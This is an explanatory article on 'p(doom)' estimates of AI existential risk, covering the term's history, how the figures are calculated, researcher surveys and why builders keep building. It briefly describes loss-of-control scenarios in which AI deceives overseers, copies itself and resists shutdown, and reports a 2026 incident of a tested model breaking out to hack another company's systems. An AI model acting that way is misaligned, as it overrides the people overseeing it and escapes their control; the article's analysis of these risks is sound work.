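# P(doom) estimates and the reasons technology builders give for continuing to build

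## What p(doom) means and where the term came from

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. People differ over which of these outcomes they count and by what date. Their estimates range from almost zero to more than 99%. Some of those who say 10% or higher are builders: people who found, lead or do technical work in organisations that develop AI or, in a few cases, cryptocurrency systems. They have kept building, and researchers, philosophers and, more recently, politicians argue about their reasons.

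Much of the public first encountered the subject in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views and that the public was asking, roughly, why anyone would race toward a technology that its own builders think could destroy everyone. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counted at least four earlier occasions since 2023 when more senior people had given much the same warning to far less effect.

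Part of the shock came from how people outside the laboratories hear a percentage. Axios explained that among AI researchers, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. To everyone else, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The writer Cal Newport heard it the second way and titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. The researchers' usage explains how a person can say such a thing calmly, but it doesn't lower the number, and someone who is deeply unsure whether a project will kill everybody still has to decide whether to continue it.

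### From a forum comment to the newspapers

Tim Tyler, a programmer, was probably the first person to write "p(doom)", in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist community. Rationalists are a loose movement of people who try to reason carefully under uncertainty and habitually put probabilities on their beliefs. Tyler was commenting on an essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, wondered whether ours was one of the "failing" Earths among the many possible ones.

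In 2010 Tyler, a sceptic, used the term to criticise organisations that warn of doom. He argued that such organisations attract the people with the highest estimates and raise money in proportion to how large their donors think the danger is, so nobody should rely on them for the true value of p(doom). His target was Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, a charity that then operated on a few hundred thousand dollars a year. Others on the forum replied that raising the alarm would be a very poor way to make money.

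That answer no longer works so well. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and many people took it as an attempt to use fear as marketing. If they were right, there would be little to explain, since a builder who doesn't believe the figure needs no special reason to continue. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) disputes that reading, based on months of conversations with dozens of people inside the companies, who were increasingly frightened in private. Their testimony comes from interested parties, but it counts against the idea that the companies invented the fear for investors.

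There is little record of the term between 2010 and late 2021, when the alignment researcher Rohin Shah used it in a published discussion with members of the institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It caught on among rationalists and AI researchers as shorthand, a dark joke and a question for new acquaintances at parties. Many of them assumed that Yudkowsky had coined it, but he had not, and he disliked it. In a thread that the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces, he complained that he had spent two decades trying to stop people trading made-up dates for the arrival of advanced AI, only to see them trade p(doom) estimates instead, as "some sort of weird astrological sign". One reader blamed Yudkowsky's essay "Death with Dignity", which discussed humanity's chances in terms of odds. Yudkowsky replied that the essay concerned changes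 in the odds and never gave an absolute number. The post's own explanation seems likelier, which is that a community that puts probabilities on everything was bound to put one on doom.

The term became widely known in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and over the following months Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, began warning publicly about its dangers. Journalists who wanted to know how worried such people were could ask for their p(doom) and get a short answer. By December, the *New York Times* was presenting it to business readers as Silicon Valley's grim new metric.

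### Two overlapping communities

LessWrong and the community around it also help explain why people in two different industries quote these figures. One is AI, where companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable models. The other is cryptocurrency, where developers write the software for blockchains, which are shared ledgers that thousands of computers keep in agreement without a central authority. Bitcoin and Ethereum are the best-known blockchains.

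The two groups have shared members and readers from the start. Hal Finney, who received the first Bitcoin payment, and Wei Dai, whose proposal for digital money Bitcoin's inventor cited, both wrote on LessWrong. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, takes part in the debate about AI risk and has given a p(doom) of about 12%. The groups also have financial ties. The Future Fund, a philanthropic body, got its money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It took AI catastrophe so seriously that, according to Bates in *Dissolving AI Risk*, it gave a 3% risk as an example of an outlandishly low estimate.

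When an Anthropic researcher gives a p(doom) of 10%, they are estimating the risk from a technology that their own company is building. Buterin works on Ethereum, which nobody expects to cause human extinction, and his 12% is about AI that other people are building. He has to decide what else to build while they develop it.

### What the builders fear

The worry is about systems that do not exist yet. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes a follow-up post in which Hubinger rated the risk from current models as "low" and said he was troubled by superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

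Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and train more capable successors with little human help, and those successors do the same. This process might lead quickly from AGI to superintelligence. Since AI research is intellectual work, an AGI could presumably do it, and the pace of research would then no longer depend on how fast human researchers think. Those researchers would also have less time to examine each new system before the next one arrived. SiliconANGLE noted that at the time of Coxon's resignation, no laboratory had announced that it had such a process running, though Anthropic and OpenAI were already automating parts of model development. In April, Anthropic had reported that its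 model Claude completed an AI research experiment with minimal human input.

Alignment is the task of making an AI system's goals and behavior match what people intend. With a weak system, a developer can see when the output is wrong and correct it. With a superintelligence, the developer could not fully follow the work he was checking, and the system might be able to tell when he was checking it. Hubinger said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for this problem.

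People who give a p(doom) generally have in mind one of three routes to catastrophe, or a mixture of them. The first is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, deceives its overseers, copies itself to other machines and resists shutdown. The second is misuse, in which a person with bad intentions relies on an AI's skill to design a biological weapon or cripple a country's infrastructure. The third is a seizure of power, in which a government, a company or a small group uses AI to make itself impossible to remove. A complete solution to alignment would prevent only loss of control, because a perfectly obedient system would also obey a terrorist or a dictator unless its makers had taught it whom to refuse.

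The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* judged that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and within weeks Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their own AI tools had carried out hacks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. These incidents suggest that two of the missing abilities, evading containment and reaching real systems, are now partly present. Breaking out of a test is still far from taking over the world, and the companies discovered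 and disclosed the incidents. In August, Anthropic still assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from automated AI research as low, but said it was less confident of this than before, IBTimes Australia reported.

### What a 10% chance is

One common way to understand a probability is as a frequency. For example, a roulette wheel lands on a given number about once in 37 spins. Humans have never gone extinct, so there is no such frequency to measure for human extinction. One could count the extinctions of other species instead, but it is far from clear how relevant those are to the risk from superintelligence.

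A p(doom) is a subjective probability, meaning a degree of belief. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?*, from the website AISafety.info, compares it to watching a match between two teams that have never met and thinking that team A has a 20% chance of winning. Someone who thinks this should regard odds of 4 to 1 against team A as fair, because on a $1 bet, a 20% chance of winning $4 balances an 80% chance of losing $1. The comparison is limited because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity dies out.

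People put a number on this belief mostly because words leave more unclear than numbers do. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she answered a question about her p(doom) by calling herself an optimist. The interviewer asked whether that meant zero, and she said it was more like 15%.

Many of these numbers are conditional, or ought to be. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another happens, and mathematicians write it with a vertical bar: P(catastrophe | superintelligence) is the chance of catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence. Leaving aside catastrophes from weaker AI, the overall figure is then

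P(catastrophe) = P(superintelligence) × P(catastrophe | superintelligence).

Suppose one researcher thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving this century and a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does. Her p(doom) is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. Her colleague is certain it will arrive and gives it a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, so his p(doom) is also 10%. If both learned that superintelligence was coming next year, her figure would double to 20% while his would stay at 10%. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King (2024) objects to the term partly because people use it for both conditional and unconditional estimates and seldom say which they mean.

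For someone deciding whether to build, the probability of doom should be conditional on that decision. Yudkowsky put this point first among his complaints. A researcher at a laboratory would need two figures, one for if she continues her work and one for if she stops. The difference between them is part of her counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens if she acts and what would have happened otherwise. A bare "10%" doesn't show how large that difference is. Her work might account for nearly all of the 10% or almost none of it, or it might even make the world safer.

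Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the world as it is has a value of 0, a world in which superintelligence goes well has a value of 100, and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. If a catastrophe counts as −500, building has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40 and looks like a good bet. If a catastrophe counts as −1,000, the expected value is −10 and building is a bad bet. Two people who agree on the 10% can therefore disagree about whether to build because they disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be.

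Builders who give a high p(doom) offer four main arguments for continuing, each of which disputes a different part of this calculation. Some argue that the benefits of advanced AI, such as cures for diseases that now kill most people, outweigh even a 10% risk. Others say that a rival would build the same thing anyway, with less care, so stopping would not lower the probability. According to Coxon, this is the prevailing belief at Anthropic, where people think that "no one else will act responsibly", so they must do it themselves. Buterin and many other Ethereum developers favour speeding up the technologies that protect people ahead of those that threaten them, a programme they call d/acc, for defensive acceleration. On that view, building the right things lowers p(doom). And some builders borrow from the Stoics, the ancient philosophers who separated what is up to us, our judgments and choices,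 from what is not. They reason that no single engineer controls the fate of the world, but each can choose to do good work.

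## How a p(doom) figure is put together

People who give a p(doom) first choose, often without saying so, which outcomes to count, by what date, on what assumptions, and whether to allow for efforts to prevent a catastrophe. They then need a way to reach a number, such as gut feeling, multiplying smaller probabilities, or averaging their own estimate with other people's. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, that no standard method exists. Because of these choices, two people who agree about everything AI is likely to do can still report very different figures.

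### Which outcome, by when, and given what

Paul Christiano ran the team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models and later joined the US AI Safety Institute. People often asked him how likely a really bad outcome from AI was, and in April 2023 he published several answers side by side. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* (Young, 2023) reproduces them. "Powerful AI" in the table means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

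| Outcome | Probability | Components |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15%: systems that humans build take over; 7%: those systems don't, but smarter ones that they build eventually do |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11%: because of a takeover; 9%: for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22%: takeover; 9%: mass death without a takeover; 15%: other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

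The first two rows overlap because 11 of the 20 points for mass death come from takeovers, so Christiano adds only the other 9 when he works out the third row. His p(doom) is therefore about 20% whether doom means takeover or mass death, but nearly 50% if it means a ruined future. By "most humans die" he meant that more than half do. He thought the probability of this was close to that of extinction, at least where no takeover was involved, but he wasn't sure. Even the word "irreversibly" is open to dispute. A reader replying to Young imagined a future that is bad but not irreversibly so, in which AI keeps a dictator alive and in power for a thousand years before things improve.

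These figures take into account the precautions that Christiano expected people to take. One reader put the chance of a bad outcome at 95% or more if the governance of AI is absent or mostly ineffective. Christiano replied that with no effort to avoid a takeover, he would raise his own 15% for systems that humans build to about 50%. He also doubted that "no effort" described a coherent scenario, since a company that wants its product to obey customers is already making some of that effort. Taken at face value, the 35-point difference is his estimate of how much everybody's precautions together reduce the risk. The reader then explained that the 95% was conditional on people's efforts proving insufficient, which is close to assuming the bad outcome.

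The date matters because risk accumulates. Let h be the chance of a catastrophe in any one year, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through t years is (1 − h)^t, so the chance of a catastrophe at some point in those t years is

1 − (1 − h)^t.

A 10% risk over a decade, which Hubinger said his estimate exceeded, equals about 1.05% a year. If the yearly risk stayed at that level for a century, the total risk would be 65%. This is less than the 100% from adding ten decades at 10% each, because the risk in later decades only matters if humanity survives the earlier ones.

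To see how much these choices can change the figure when combined, imagine an engineer whose beliefs stay fixed. She thinks there is a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence in 2036, and that otherwise nobody will build it this century. She gives humans a 2% chance of permanently losing control to it each year once it exists. She expects one in four such losses to kill everyone at once, and the rest to leave people alive under machine rule.

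| Question | Calculation | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI kill everyone by 2046? | 0.5 × (1 − 0.98^10) × 0.25 | 2% |
| Will AI kill everyone or permanently take control by 2046? | 0.5 × (1 − 0.98^10) | 9% |
| Will it do so by 2100? | 0.5 × (1 − 0.98^64) | 36% |
| Will it do so by 2100 if someone builds superintelligence? | 1 − 0.98^64 | 73% |

Each row changes one part of the question, first the definition, then the time horizon, then the condition. Her answer rises from 2% to 73% although she hasn't changed her mind, so a journalist could honestly present her as an optimist or a doomer, depending on which figure they quoted.

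The most doubtful assumption in this example is that the yearly risk is constant. Christiano thought almost all of the takeover risk fell within ten years of powerful AI, so on his view a longer horizon adds little risk once powerful AI has arrived. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* made a similar point about older scenarios in which one AI system quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone. Another commenter described people who expect today's language models never to reach AGI but think real AGI would be hard to align. Such people could consistently give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

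### Multiplying the steps

Most people find it hard to say anything sensible about the probability of human extinction. It may be easier to estimate the chances of the separate events that would have to lead there, and then to multiply them. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, proposed doing this with four statements, all of which assume that society makes no relevant change to its rules:

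- A: within ten years, people know how to build a superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone deliberately tells such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone instructs such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance with a strong drive to preserve itself.
- D: given A, and given B or C, existing defences are enough to protect us.

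A catastrophe needs A to be true, at least one of B and C to be true, and D to be false. The chance that neither B nor C is true is (1 − P_B) × (1 − P_C), if the two are independent, so the chance of at least one is 1 minus that. The whole risk is then approximately

P_A × [1 − (1 − P_B) × (1 − P_C)] × (1 − P_D).

Bengio left the values for his readers to fill in. Suppose a reader picks 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.4 for C and 0.3 for D. The bracket comes to 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58, and the result is 0.5 × 0.58 × 0.7, or about 20%. Grey and Segerie list the same figure for Bengio himself, but other inputs would also produce it. A reader who keeps the same B and C but is 95% sure of A and gives existing defences a 64% chance of working also gets about 20%. The same figure can therefore come mainly from uncertainty about whether the dangerous technology will arrive, or from counting on existing defences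 to hold.

The formula is useful partly because it separates the points where someone could intervene. B and C concern whether anyone with access to such a system will misuse it or set it up badly. Bengio noted that cutting access by a factor of 1,000 would therefore cut the overall risk by almost as much. His estimate also assumes that governments do nothing new, so someone who accepts all his inputs but expects governments to act should forecast a lower number.

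The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four ways. In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard and nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. If neither happens, alignment may save us, because the goals of the powerful systems keep them from destroying humanity. Failing that, there is oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Humanity needs only one of these to work, so doom requires all four to fail:

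P(doom) is the product of four probabilities. The first is the probability that AI progress does not reach a technical plateau. The second is the probability that there is no ban, given no technical plateau. The third is the probability that alignment fails, given neither a technical plateau nor a ban. The fourth is the probability that oversight fails, given neither a technical plateau nor a ban, and given that alignment has failed.

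The authors then consider several imaginary people. The percentages under the four headings are each person's estimates of the chance that a layer of protection works, given that the earlier ones have failed.

| Person | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
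| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's p(doom) is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although the pessimist's chance of failure on any single layer is only nine times as high. Multiplication compounds modest differences, which helps explain why intelligent people give figures so far apart.

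Cappelen and colleagues do not claim to know the right inputs, but they argue that the strong optimist is unreasonable and that p(doom) is probably at least 5%. Even if someone gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving us, there is still a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep p(doom) below 5%, that person must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will then work. They doubt that anyone is justified in being that confident, because companies are spending heavily on capabilities, a ban would have to bind every country, and no safety mechanism is perfectly reliable.

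This is a fair challenge to people who say the risk is negligible. However, the 5% depends on an unusually long horizon of the next few thousand years. A scientific obstacle that delayed AI by thirty years would matter little on that scale but a great deal to an engineer deciding what to work on this decade. The paper also defines doom more narrowly than Christiano does in one respect. Its definition covers extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not a world in which AI systems hold political power and let humans run their own lives. Christiano would presumably have called that a takeover.

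### How multiplication can mislead

A long chain of steps tends to produce a low number. If doom requires four things to happen and each has an 80% chance, p(doom) is 41%. With ten steps at 80% each, it is 11%. This calculation is sound if the ten steps really are separate. But a person who divides one 80% step into two equal halves should give each half about 89%, and may instead write down 80% again because each half also seems likely. A sceptic can therefore lower the number just by describing the catastrophe in more detail. Listing many ways to survive, none of them certain to fail, can also lower it, because doom then requires all of them to fail.

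A chain also covers only the route that its author thought of. In Christiano's breakdown, takeover accounts for 22 of the 46 percentage points, so even a perfectly accurate chain of steps to takeover would leave out more than half of the risk he estimated. One remedy is to draw a tree instead. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* presents one built by a team at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, in which users enter their own probabilities and see how much the total moves when they change an assumption. According to a second post in the series, each branch has a probability that its scenario happens and a probability of doom if it does. Multiplying along each branch and adding the results gives the total. The results can be added because the branches at each level are mutually exclusive. But the tree can still be missing a branch, and if it is missing a way to survive, the total is too high.

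The assumption most likely to be wrong without anyone noticing is that the steps are independent. The moderate optimist gives each of four layers of protection a 50% chance of working and arrives at 6.25%. But he may have chosen 50% because he thinks AI is equally likely to be easy to handle, with each layer having a 90% chance of working, or hard to handle, with each having a 10% chance. All four layers then fail with probability 0.1^4, or 0.01%, in the easy case and 0.9^4, or 65.61%, in the hard case. The average is about 33%, more than five times his original answer.

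The formula in *AI Survival Stories* allows for this, because it uses the chance that each layer fails given that the earlier ones have failed. If the first layer fails, he is probably in the hard world, and he should raise his chance that the second layer fails from 50% to 82%. People filling in such a table have to remember to make this adjustment at every step. Bengio advises calculating the product separately for each set of plausible inputs and then averaging the results, which avoids the problem if the inputs within each set are consistent with one another.

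The layers can also work against one another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Since nothing terrible has happened, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger AI gets past the safety system and destroys humanity. In this example, successful oversight lowered the chance of a ban. Improving one probability in the chain can therefore make another worse, though Cappelen and colleagues rightly warn against concluding that engineers should let accidents happen.

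### Allowing for what other people think

In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton said his own estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe was "more than 50 percent", a remark that appears in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He said he doesn't usually give that number because other people think the risk is lower. When he takes into account the opinions of everyone he knows, he puts it at 10% to 20%.

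Forecasters call the first kind of estimate an inside view or an independent impression, and the second an all-things-considered view. Hinton has a good reason to move from the first to the second, because if equally well-informed people have seen the same evidence and disagree with him, he has no obvious ground for assuming that he is right. But the move can be very large. If the people he knows say 5% on average, moving from 50% to 15% by a simple weighted average means giving his own estimate a weight of only two ninths.

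An all-things-considered view is the better guide to action for the person who holds it, but an independent impression tells everyone else more. If Hinton publishes a number that already includes his friends' opinions, and his friends then adjust towards it, they are partly counting their own opinions twice. Lists of famous people's p(doom) rarely distinguish the two. Grey and Segerie list Christiano at 46% and Hinton at 10–20%, which makes Christiano look much more worried, but Hinton's independent impression would place him above Christiano.

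The blogger Liam Robins shows his working in more detail than almost anyone, and his estimates show how much depends on this last step. In 2025 he put his p(doom) at 3.38%. In August 2026 he gave a figure about five times as high in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026). Both times he began with a list of eleven claims by Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk. Shapira says anyone who rejects doom must accept at least one of the claims, such as that AGI isn't coming soon or that an unaligned superintelligence would spare us.

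Over the year, Robins revised a few of these estimates. He put the chance that AGI is far off at 5%, down from 15%, and the chance that intelligence brings moral goodness with it at 15%, down from 30%. He put the chance that humans would notice a misaligned AGI and stop it in time at 30%, up from 20%, because several alarming but limited incidents had made companies and governments pay attention. Overall, his inside-view p(doom) rose from about 37.5% to 42.22%.

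Most of the increase came from Robins revising a reduction he had made in 2025. He had thought 37.5% far too high and had cut it by a factor of more than ten for three reasons. Earlier predictions of the end of the world had all been wrong, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) thought humanity would probably be fine, and the developers and officials who knew the technology best seemed to agree. In 2026 he dropped the first reason. He argued that most people who had predicted doom were cranks, whereas AI and nuclear weapons are the only technologies whose own leading experts have warned of extinction. He added that nobody would be around to record a prediction of extinction that came true.

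He also dropped the third, which he now considered naive. Developers may see the risk and build anyway because they think the benefits are worth it or feel trapped in a race. If he is right, continuing to build AI is poor evidence that a developer thinks it is safe.

That left the superforecasters, whose median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%. He gave them a weight of 60% and himself 40%:

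0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

If Robins had applied his new method to his old inside view, he would have got 15.5%. So a year of news about AI accounts for roughly 2 of the 14 points by which his figure rose, and the change of method accounts for the other 12. The result also depends heavily on how he weights and combines the numbers. The year before, he had given the superforecasters a weight of 80%, and using that weight again would have given him 9%. He mentions that he could have combined the numbers logarithmically instead. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, a common way of pooling forecasts, gives about 5% with the same inputs and the same 60% weight.

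The two numbers Robins combined don't measure quite the same thing. The superforecasters estimated the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, which includes catastrophes short of extinction but excludes a takeover in which few people die. Robins calls the 60% largely arbitrary and says he has wide error bars in both directions. The decimals in 17.42% make the arithmetic easy to follow but don't mean the estimate is precise.

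Christiano asked readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question on different days. A reader of *Stop talking about p(doom)* complained that an estimate which could be off by a factor of ten either way gives no information, since 10% could then mean anything from 1% to 100%. Another replied that the factor of ten should apply to the odds. An estimate of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, which could then be anywhere from 1 to 90 to 10 to 9, or about 1% to 53%. That range is still very wide, but it excludes both one in a million and near-certain doom.

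### Whether the term is worth keeping

Isaac King would like people to give up the term altogether. Besides the confusion between conditional and unconditional estimates, he objects that the same number can reflect different beliefs. People may report a low p(doom) because they doubt that language models can become AGI, because they doubt that AGI would quickly turn into superintelligence, or because they think superintelligence would be easy to align. Each of these views needs a separate discussion, but the bare number encourages people to argue about the number instead. King also thinks it persuades nobody. Most people find explicit probabilities strange, and when one is attached to a claim that already sounds strange, they dismiss both. Campaigners made the world take climate change and nuclear war seriously while leaving the probabilities mostly to academic work. His last complaint is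 that a high p(doom) has become a sign of group membership, which gives people a reason to state one even if they don't believe it.

A commenter on King's essay illustrates the ambiguity with an invented conversation. Alice and Bob both think that humans will very probably lose control of their future to AI and that AI will probably not kill everyone. Alice, who counts the loss of control as doom, says 90%. Bob counts only extinction, so he says 5% and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice now believes that Bob thinks humans will almost certainly stay in charge, when he expects them to lose control and is willing to accept that. They agree about what will happen but disagree about whether it would be acceptable, and neither can tell this from the numbers. The LessWrong post *Taboo p(doom)* points out that two people can also give the same figure when one means AI taking humans apart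 for their atoms and the other means a gradual loss of influence in which nobody dies and most people live very well. Those two people would probably want different things done about it.

Robins answers, correctly, that a word with several meanings is still useful if speakers say which one they mean, but King's complaint is that they usually don't. An AI safety researcher gave a better reply in the comments on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*. The researcher agreed that "doom" can mean takeover, extinction or other losses, but still thought that anyone working to prevent a takeover should have a rough idea of how likely one is. In that work, the researcher constantly thinks about how the risk changes depending on whether AI systems are scheming against their developers, or whether the leading company is responsible and has a three-year lead over its rivals.

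King could accept nearly all of that, since he does not object to probabilities for clearly described events among people who understand them. His advice is good for newspaper interviews and lists of celebrities, but it is less helpful to a builder deciding whether to continue, who needs a separate figure for each option. The researcher's list of conditional risks is far more useful for that decision than a single p(doom), and very few of the builders who have publicly given a number have published anything like it.

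## What surveys and forecasters report, and how far to trust the numbers

Hinton and Robins both allowed for other people's opinions, and surveys record what some of those opinions are. Since 2016, researchers have asked AI scientists, safety specialists, superforecasters, the audience at a book talk and, most recently, AI models for their P(doom). The median answers range from under 1% to about 70%, so at least some of these groups must be badly wrong.

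### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the longest series of surveys. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. A second group answered the same question for the next 100 years only, with a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. A third group considered only catastrophes that result from people being unable to control advanced AI, and gave a median of 10%.

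Taken together, these answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Each group saw a different question, so no individual respondent was inconsistent. The most likely explanation is that naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

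When the results came out in January 2024, headlines said researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts. Those headlines were wrong because the question also covered disempowerment, which people can survive, and because 5% was only the median answer from a group that disagreed widely.

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 but did not publish the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, until September 2026. It sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. On the general question, the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across the three wordings combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The fullest press account is Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói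 félnek* (2026).

The doubling of the median makes the change look bigger than it probably was. People tend to answer in round numbers, so many say 5% or 10% and few say anything in between. The median can therefore jump from around 5% to 10% when the share of respondents who say 10% or more rises from 49% to 51%. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. The distribution is more informative than the median or the mean. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reads from the survey's chart that a quarter of respondents were at 1% or below and a quarter were at 25% or above. He concludes that a field this divided can't agree on anything.

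Researchers also disagree about how fast AI should develop. AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years. A faster pace got 34%, the current one 29% and a slower one 34%. If the people who answered this question resembled those who gave probabilities, at least one researcher in six put the risk at 10% or more and still did not choose a slower pace. The attitude that puzzled the public in September 2026 is therefore fairly common in the field, well beyond a few famous companies.

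### What the same people worry about

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, think AI Impacts asks the wrong question. They think asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. In June and July 2024, they invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take a survey, and they analysed 4,260 responses. The one open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

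Only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main worry. The most common answer was malicious use (10.6%), followed by careless or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4%, so as many as 7% may have had a main worry related to p(doom). Overall, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or matched its risks.

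Because the question allowed only one answer, it can't show that the other 97% think the risk is negligible. As Portfolio notes, a person can take an extreme risk seriously while other problems occupy them day to day. But a 10% chance of losing everything is far worse than a flood of fake videos, so why so few chose the extreme risk still needs explaining. A difference between the two samples can't account for it, since the same pattern appears within the AI Impacts survey. There, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information over the next thirty years, and 46% had that much concern about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

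Some respondents may expect the catastrophe to come much later, since the general question has no time limit. Others may have given a number after hardly considering the question. If many did, the median is weak evidence of what researchers believe.

### Safety specialists, a lecture audience and language models

People who think about the question for a living give higher estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25%, the mean 34% and the range 5% to 95%. One respondent put extinction below 10% and thought disempowerment was much more likely, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

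It is hard to know how much of this reflects expertise, because people who look into the danger and decide it is small usually move on to other work and don't attend the summit. One critic also complained that the organisers had invited people who shared a cluster of views, recommended memos by its central figures and then polled the guests. The organisers replied that many guests had probably answered before they read much, which addresses the complaint about the memos but not the one about who was invited.

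*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured how far an hour of argument can shift people's views, using a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares himself gave the talk, and his book argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. Kestin questioned him on stage and raised counterarguments. Of about 180 people who attended, 89 filled in the survey both before and after. They answered the AI Impacts question by choosing one of seven ranges, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

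The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using midpoints. As with AI Impacts, the mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered theirs. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

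So newcomers' estimates are easy to shift, at least for an evening. The shift may not have been towards the truth, and a persuasive sceptic might have moved them the other way. Before Soares spoke, people who had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* already had a median estimate ten times that of the AI researchers in 2023.

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question word for word (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). Their median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers who answered in 2023. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave somewhat higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest.

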